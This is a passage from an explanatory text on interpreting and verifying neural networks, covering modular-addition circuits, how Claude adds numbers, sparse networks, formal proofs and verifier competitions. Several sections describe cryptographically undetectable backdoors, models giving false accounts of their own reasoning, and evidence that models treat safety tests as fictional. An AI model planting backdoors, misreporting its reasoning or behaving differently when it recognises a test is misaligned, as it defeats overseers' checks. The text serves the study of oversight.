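For 9 + 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°, or 2 on the clock face, which is the correct answer for 9 + 5.

The network never converts the angle back into a number. Instead, it gives every possible answer a score, cos(*x* + *y* − *z*), where *z* is the angle of that answer. It can work this out from values it already has, because

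cos(*x* + *y* − *z*) = cos(*x* + *y*) cos *z* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *z*

In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the one next to it 0.998. The network uses five circles at once, which widens the gap. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. If all the circles count equally, the answer one higher scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

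Nanda and colleagues found these five rates of repetition throughout the network. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines at just one of the rates. In the final step, ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each circle) carried nearly all the information. The researchers then altered the network and measured its loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer.

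| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

A uniform guess among 113 answers has a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the full network, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Few explanations of a trained network have evidence this strong. But 79 units do not fit the formula, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

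A computer can check the network's addition on all 12,769 pairs almost instantly, without anyone reading the network's procedure, and a programmer who needed the sum would write `(a + b) % 113`. The result is valuable because it shows that a learned procedure can be a real algorithm that people can recover. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric mechanism in a network that generates images, so the mechanism is not limited to transformers of this kind.

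### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some add differently. They call the method above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza".

The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs. On a clock face, 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies at an angle of 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies on the rim at 30°. Both midpoints are on the same straight line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

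The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the sums are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. The network makes up for this by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one of these networks with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

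The method a network learns depends on its design. The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the network could use attention, and found that the learned method changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as they increased it.

Both kinds of network can answer every pair correctly, so the researchers could not tell them apart by testing their answers. Instead, they used the scores the networks give to answers. In a pizza network, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

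By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. They left the other methods for later study. So even for a task that fits in one line of code, an engineer who knows how one network works cannot infer how the next one will. After retraining, someone has to check the explanation again, as well as repeat the tests.

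*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are less different than they appear, because both carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders after division by several suitable smaller numbers. Similarly, each circle narrows down the possible answers, and the circles together identify the correct one.

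This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the two papers describe the networks at different levels of detail. The abstract description is enough to explain why the answers are right, but predicting which pairs will go wrong when a circle is damaged requires knowing whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company released in October 2024. They could not interpret its units directly, so they used a replacement model that imitates those units with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. For a single prompt, the researchers diagrammed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then tested the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the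 original model.

For 36 + 59, the diagram contains two main paths. One estimates the sum, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and gets a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so this method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

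The last-digit feature was also active in text with no plus sign. In one list of references, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 36 plus the year before the first volume, which ended in 9. Adding 6 and 9 gives a last digit of 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the addition, because the researchers could predict how the last digit would change.

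When Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model to explain how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found no sign of this schoolbook method in the diagram for the answer 95, which contained the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and that training shaped the way it adds through a separate process.

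*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". It classifies individual units by the results they respond to, such as those in a certain range or with a certain digit pattern. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues found, since a rough size and a last digit are both partial clues. The disagreement is mostly over whether a set of clues that reliably gives the right answer should be called an algorithm. For someone who wants to rely on the answers, it matters more whether the clues are enough for every pair of numbers, and neither description establishes that.

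Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that language models represent numbers digit by digit, which also fits the last-digit path. A network can learn a more orderly method if addition is all it has to learn. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer only to add whole numbers. They worked out its whole procedure, including the rare cases, and report no known way to make it fail.

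The account of 36 + 59 is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model did. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, and the method takes the attention weights as given without explaining them. Each diagram covers only one prompt, so the one for 36 + 59 does not prove that the model adds 47 and 85 in the same way.

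### Written and unwritten steps

The model produced its false account of carrying the 1 after it had already answered. A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer, because it comes before the answer and can affect it, as it did in the small transformers that generated intermediate steps for parity.

But a model can also produce the steps to justify an answer it has already reached. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its 2025 work, describes a model that started with the final number in a math problem and then produced steps that led to it. Such steps may look just like a real calculation. An auditor can test them by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

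Even a chain of thought that passes this test may leave something out. A shortcut mentioned in the chain is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model did not use one.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to look for steps that a model does not write down. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens contains a pattern of internal values that tends to make the model produce that word, either next or later. The researchers calculated these patterns by averaging across a thousand texts. Applying the lens to the model's internal values at some point in its work gives a ranked list of words.

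In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output.

They also checked that the patterns affect what the model does. Asked to think of a sport and name it, the model said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" pattern for the "Rugby" pattern before it answered, it said "Rugby". In a larger experiment, they divided the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%, even though it made up about 93% of the representation.

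The lens can therefore reveal intermediate results that a chain of thought leaves out. In some safety evaluations, it also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing those patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. This is a reason to be careful with the results of behavioural tests, since a good score may depend partly on the model having represented the test as a test.

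The lens still misses a great deal. It works with single tokens, but many concepts take several. Its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The part it can decompose into words accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal values. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which presents the work to general readers, compares the rest to the brain activity that controls posture and breathing. If the lens shows the word "trick", someone should find out why, but the word's absence does not rule out a trick.

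### Training a network to be readable

All these methods start with a network that nobody designed to be read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train more readable networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

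They trained the networks on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss.

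The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single. A programmer could turn this description into a few lines of code.

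Such a description can show where a network will fail. For example, one circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, a simple list of 10 tokens gives an average of 1/10. A list within a list has two open brackets, but if the text is 20 tokens long, the average is also 1/10, so the network cannot distinguish the two.

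Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that it would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers knew which inputs to try because they had read the mechanism, much as Bloch could tell from the line that adds `low` and `high` which lists would break binary search.

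Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the network worse at predicting code. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not been able to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They picked three circuits that looked simple, and explaining each one took about a day. They don't expect these networks ever to match the best language models.

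They hope instead to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse network together with connections that translate its internal values into those of an ordinary network. Changing the sparse network's record of the quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary network was likely to produce. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a large fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks, but not in the ordinary network used for comparison.

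### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Ablation tests an explanation only on the inputs that researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

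Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, and the network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For 5, 10, 11 and 12, the 12 gets about 73% of the weight, so the network outputs 12.

There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the most direct proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. The explanation allows a shorter proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, if competing numbers cannot cause a wrong answer separately, they cannot cause one together. To cover the input 7, 20, 50, 31, the proof can check simpler inputs such as 7, 7, 50, 31 and 20, 20, 50, 31. The number of cases then grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power.

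Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. They assume worst-case values for whatever the explanation leaves out, so the network's actual accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy they prove.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on most of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

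The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is only 4.6 percentage points lower. The third guarantees only 70% accuracy for networks that are almost always right, which shows how much a worst-case assumption can weaken a guarantee. Other proofs of about the same length guaranteed between almost nothing and 67.5%, depending on how tightly they bounded the effect of the unexplained parts.

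The gap is useful because it measures how good the explanation is. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for networks that the explanation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures both how accurate and how simple an explanation is. A vague explanation that sounds convincing gets no credit, because it does not shorten the proof.

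The main obstacle is that small errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, each error was small, and so was the actual combined error. But they had no proof that the errors would not all go in the same direction, and the worst case was bad enough to make the guarantee useless. Large networks have many more layers for errors to pass through.

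These transformers also had a single, attention-only layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers have since obtained useful guarantees for networks that do modular addition, but that the main barrier to using the method on larger models is that people still have to write each proof by hand. Researchers have begun to automate parts of the process. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees. General-purpose verifiers don't need an explanation of how the network works, but they mostly prove that small changes to particular inputs do not change the answer.

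### Flaws that someone has hidden

The networks discussed so far are hard to read because nobody designed them to be readable, but someone might also design one to mislead people who inspect it. A backdoor is a planted flaw that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

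Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose a company trains a network for a bank to decide on loans. It can add a component that approves the loan if the last digits of the application contain a valid signature, and then sell signatures to applicants. The network behaves as it should on every other application, and no tester without the key can find an application that triggers the backdoor.

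Someone who read this network's internals might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for certain learning methods that start with randomly chosen features and train only the part of the model that combines them. The attacker chooses the features deliberately but makes them look random. Even someone with the full design, all the weights and the training data cannot tell the result from an honestly trained model.

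The theorem applies to proofs as well as inspection. An efficient method for proving that honest models of this kind have no backdoor would also distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

Reading networks can still be useful. The second construction covers only some learning methods and doesn't apply to the networks behind current language models. Accidental flaws such as the hospital shortcut have no cryptography protecting them, and neither do some planted ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors made by tampering with training data are of a different kind. It also cites work from 2025 on removing backdoors without detecting them first. But the theorem rules out any general promise that an expert with full access to a network would find every flaw in it. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore can't rely on inspection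 alone and needs evidence about who trained the network and how.

### Reading a large code base

Written code can also be hard to understand. The line `x = x * (1 - b) + (1 - x) * b` does the same job as the `if` in the parity program, but few people would see that at a glance. Obfuscation tools make such changes throughout a program without changing its output. They replace names with meaningless ones, scramble the order of the steps and add code that does nothing. Companies use these tools to protect their products from copying, and attackers use them to hide malicious code.

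In 2024, someone who had spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, planted a backdoor in it. As in the loan example, only the holder of a secret key could have used the backdoor, which would have let them run commands on many Linux servers. The source code was public, but the attacker had hidden the harmful part in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because, as a side effect, it made logging in take about half a second longer than it should have.

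Once Freund had a reason to look, though, he and others could work out within days how the backdoor got into the program and which versions contained it, because they had the names, the build instructions and a record of every change to the source. A network's training records can show which data it was trained on, but not which weights a particular example affected or what those weights now do.

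An organisation can also refuse code that its reviewers can't follow, and the author can usually rewrite it without making it much slower. To meet the same demand, a network's developer would currently have to provide a weight-sparse network, which takes 100 to 1,000 times the computation and is practical only at a small scale.

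## Proving properties of programs and of networks

Even careful reviewers miss faults in code they can follow. In a machine-checked proof, people write the argument that a program is correct in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. A user then has to trust the checker, the specification and the assumptions, but not the people who wrote the argument.

### A kernel and a compiler

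seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the memory and devices that each program can use. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and never writes past the end of a buffer, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Before the proof, testing and use had exposed 16 faults in the C code. Work on the proof exposed another 144.

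Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Updating it after a change to the kernel also takes a lot of work. One later feature affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year.

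The 2009 proof assumes that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly code are correct. For some processors, later work removed the need to trust the compiler by comparing the compiled program with the C code. The proof still assumes correct hardware, and real hardware can violate that assumption. In 2014, researchers showed that reading one part of some memory chips rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in neighbouring parts, an effect called Rowhammer. The proof cannot rule this out because it assumes that a value in memory stays the same until a program changes it.

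Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, proved that the machine code produced by the C compiler CompCert behaves only in ways that the source program allows, provided that the source program has a defined meaning. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, roughly three-quarters of them proof.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs and compares the results of compiling them in different ways. Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers tested. Six processor-years of testing found no case where the proved parts of CompCert produced wrong code. The bugs that Csmith did find in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the formal description of the target processor, which set no limit on a number that must fit into 16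 bits in the real instruction.

### Automatic proofs about ordinary code

Experts wrote the seL4 and CompCert proofs by hand, with some help from software. An automatic verifier needs only the program and the property to prove, but it cannot reach an answer for some programs. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

The largest comparison of such tools is the yearly Competition on Software Verification. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe how the latest round ran 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. Each task combines a program with one of six properties:

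- the program never calls a particular function, usually one that signals an error
- it uses memory safely
- it has released all its memory by the time it ends
- arithmetic on signed integers never overflows
- parallel parts of the program never interfere through unprotected shared data
- the program always ends

The programs include Linux device drivers, standard command-line tools and parts of the software that isolates virtual machines on Intel processors, so the tools are not limited to toy examples. But five of the six properties apply to any program, and a payroll program could satisfy all five and still pay everyone the wrong amount. To rule that out, a programmer has to add a check that calls the error function when the amount is wrong, which requires knowing the right amount.

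The competition also asks verifiers for evidence, called witnesses, so that separate programs can check their answers. When a verifier answers that a property holds, its witness can contain loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time round a loop. In the parity program, the invariant is that `odd` is 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd. For C programs, however, the competition had no format for showing that memory use is safe or that parallel parts do not interfere, so users have to trust the verifier on those two properties. Beyer and Strejček regret that C and Java lack clear formal semantics, because a verifier and a compiler may therefore interpret the same program differently.

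### Bounding a network's output

Proofs about networks are easier in one respect, because a network with a fixed number of layers has no loops. A verifier with enough time can therefore settle many properties that are undecidable for programs in general, but the time needed can be impractically long.

The units in many networks compute ReLU(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two such units:

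*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

In ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), one term is always zero and the other is the absolute value of *x*, so for inputs from −1 to 1 the output lies between 0 and 1. A verifier has to compute such bounds, and the simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit in turn. Both *x* and −*x* lie in [−1, 1], so ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) each lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2].

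That range is correct but too wide. An output of 2 would require *x* to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, and the intervals don't record that both units receive the same *x*. The method therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, although this is true.

Splitting the input range at 0 gives the true output range, [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], the first unit always gives 0 and the second gives a value in [0, 1], so their sum is in [0, 1]. On [0, 1], the second unit always gives 0 and the first gives a value in [0, 1], so the sum is again in [0, 1].

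The best current tools use linear bounds, which often avoid a split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

*f*(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

The bound keeps *x* as a variable until the end, so the two *x* terms cancel, and the verifier gets the right maximum without splitting anything. In larger networks the lines lose accuracy, because gaps like the one at *z* = 0, where the line is at 0.5 and ReLU gives 0, can build up over many layers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods "can make stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but says they work well in practice.

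A typical verifier first searches for an input that breaks the property, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example. If it finds none, it calculates bounds. If those are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem into parts and recalculates the bounds for each. It stops when it finds a counterexample, when the bounds prove the property for every part, or when it runs out of time.

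### Why the work can double with each unit

A verifier can split on whether a unit is on (its input is positive) or off, instead of splitting the input range. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to analyse. Each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so ten units give 1,024 cases and 300 give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on the approach.

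The verifier can skip many of the cases. In the small network above, two units give four combinations, but *x* and −*x* can't both be positive, so the verifier can discard the combination that requires both. It can also stop splitting a case once the bounds prove the property there, so it doesn't have to check the smaller cases within it.

No known method avoids the exponential growth for every network, and probably none exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for any one of these many problems would give a fast method for all of them.

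The proof shows that a network can encode a logical formula. Suppose the variables *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and one clause of the formula is "*a* or not *b* or *c*". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*)

is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute such a value for every clause and add them up, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the whole formula is true. More units can exclude fractions, since *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the total can reach the number of clauses could also tell quickly whether any formula of this kind can be true, which is a famous NP-complete problem.

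This result concerns the hardest networks, and verifiers often do better on the networks people want to check. They can even do well on networks that encode formulas. In the 2026 competition for network verifiers, four tools settled all 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables.

### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for much of the certified computer hardware on aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft would be at the same height. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

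Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It gives a score to each of five pieces of advice, namely "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The researchers stated ten properties, including these:

- If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
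- In the same situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score.
- If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict".
- If the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn.

The program Reluplex first finds values that satisfy all the network's linear equations, treating each unit's input and output as unrelated. It then repairs units whose output does not match their input, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when repairs keep failing. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that this often lets Reluplex disregard many of the nonlinear constraints, which cause most of the difficulty. Even so, some properties took days to check, and some runs never finished.

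By 2026, three tools could each settle all 186 combinations of property and network in the competition, within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Most of the counterexamples concern the second property in the list. In these, the network ranks "clear of conflict" last although the other aircraft is distant and slow, which could cause an unnecessary turn but not a collision. After retraining, an engineer could repeat all these proofs in an afternoon without writing any by hand, whereas a change to seL4 can take months of expert work.

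ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so an aviation expert can state what the networks should do across a range of situations. The networks are tiny, with about 13,000 parameters each. When experts are unsure what the right advice is, they can look it up in the original table.

The ten properties do not cover most of the networks' behaviour. Each also concerns a single decision, whereas a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how both aircraft move in between. Other verifiers account for this by combining the network with equations of motion, so their proofs apply to the real system only as far as the equations describe it accurately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of a competition for such tools, in which four tools attempted 12 problems where a network controls a modelled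 physical system.

### The network verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared tools every year since 2020. A task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. The competition then scales each tool's points on a set of tasks so that the best tool gets 100.

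Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and splitting on graphics processors. It settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, compared with 1,101 for the tool that settled fewest.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. The rise from 2,575 does not measure progress, because the main track had grown from 16 sets of tasks to 24. The table gives the winner's 2026 results on some of them.

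| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
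| Whole main track | | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The 94% overstates what the tools can do, since nearly a third of the tasks come from the tiny sentence classifiers. Without those, the winner settled 91% of the remaining tasks. People also choose the tasks with current tools in mind, so an engineer can't tell from either figure how likely a tool is to succeed on a new network.

How hard it is to prove a network's properties depends on more than its size. VGG16, an image network from 2014, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and did not settle over a third of the transformers' properties. The VGG16 properties are narrow, and some let only a single pixel change, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers multiply values from different positions together and use softmax, and both are harder to bound than ReLU. The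 transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

One tool, ACT, answered "proved" for all 200 transformer properties, but this result needs confirmation. The people who built the tasks had removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time might not lose any points. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.

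Verifiers are software, and their own bugs can make them give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, including the winner, which gave one. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a reported proof usually comes with nothing short to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would matter even more if AI wrote the verifiers, as it did for Vibecheck, the tool in second place. A two-person team built Vibecheck over two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, and it gave no answer that the organisers counted as wrong.

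Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs on which a network violated a property on one machine but not on another. A proof about exact arithmetic can therefore fail for the network as it runs on a computer when the result is very close to the limit.

DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG16 and about 10 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. It also has many more layers than those transformers, and bounds become looser with every layer. No verifier is close to proving a useful property of a whole model of this size. The tools also work on inputs of a fixed size, so a proof that a network computes parity correctly for every 32-bit string would not cover 33-bit strings, whereas the short proof about the parity program covers every length.

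### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, someone also has to define which of all possible images show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition in terms of pixels, and faster tools would not change this.

Researchers usually prove local robustness. They take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that the network gives it that label after any change of at most ε to each colour value. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness.

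Ladner and colleagues give certified accuracies for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On small photographs in ten categories, one network classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true figure lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For changes of up to 8 steps, a second network had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, and it classified only 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. For now, getting a guarantee means accepting considerably lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Madry and colleagues' network, which was trained on attacked pictures but came with no proof, classified 87.3% of them correctly when they were unaltered.

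The guarantee is also narrow. Two photographs of the same pedestrian taken a second apart differ by far more than 8 steps in many places, so a proof for one does not cover the other. Nor does robustness show that a network's labels are correct, since a network that labelled every image "pedestrian" would be perfectly robust. If the pneumonia network relied on signs of the hospital too large for a change of ε to remove, a robustness proof would not reveal it.

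Some of the competition's tasks use changes with more physical meaning. In one set, the camera moves slightly, and the verifier must prove that the network still recognises the object. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of these 100 tasks, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a second network draws pictures of a car at a given distance, controlled by five numbers, and the property is that the first network estimates the distance correctly. A person can state this property because it is about distance instead of pixels. The proof covers only pictures the second network can draw, and nobody has proved that those include every real view of a car.

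Language has the same problem. The sentence classifiers in the table are meant to recognise, among other things, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Another network first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and found the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer for every list in the box. The box contains infinitely many lists, most of which may not correspond to any sentence, but a new wording of the same question can still fall outside it.

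### Guarantees from random noise

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) show how to certify much larger networks by accepting a small chance of error. Their method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the original network.

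It works because moving a picture slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. Suppose the noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all possible noisy copies get the label "cat". Let Φ(*z*) be the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*. If someone changes the picture by a total distance *r* (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the fraction labelled "cat" is still at least

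Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *r*/σ)

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means for every *r* below σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*).

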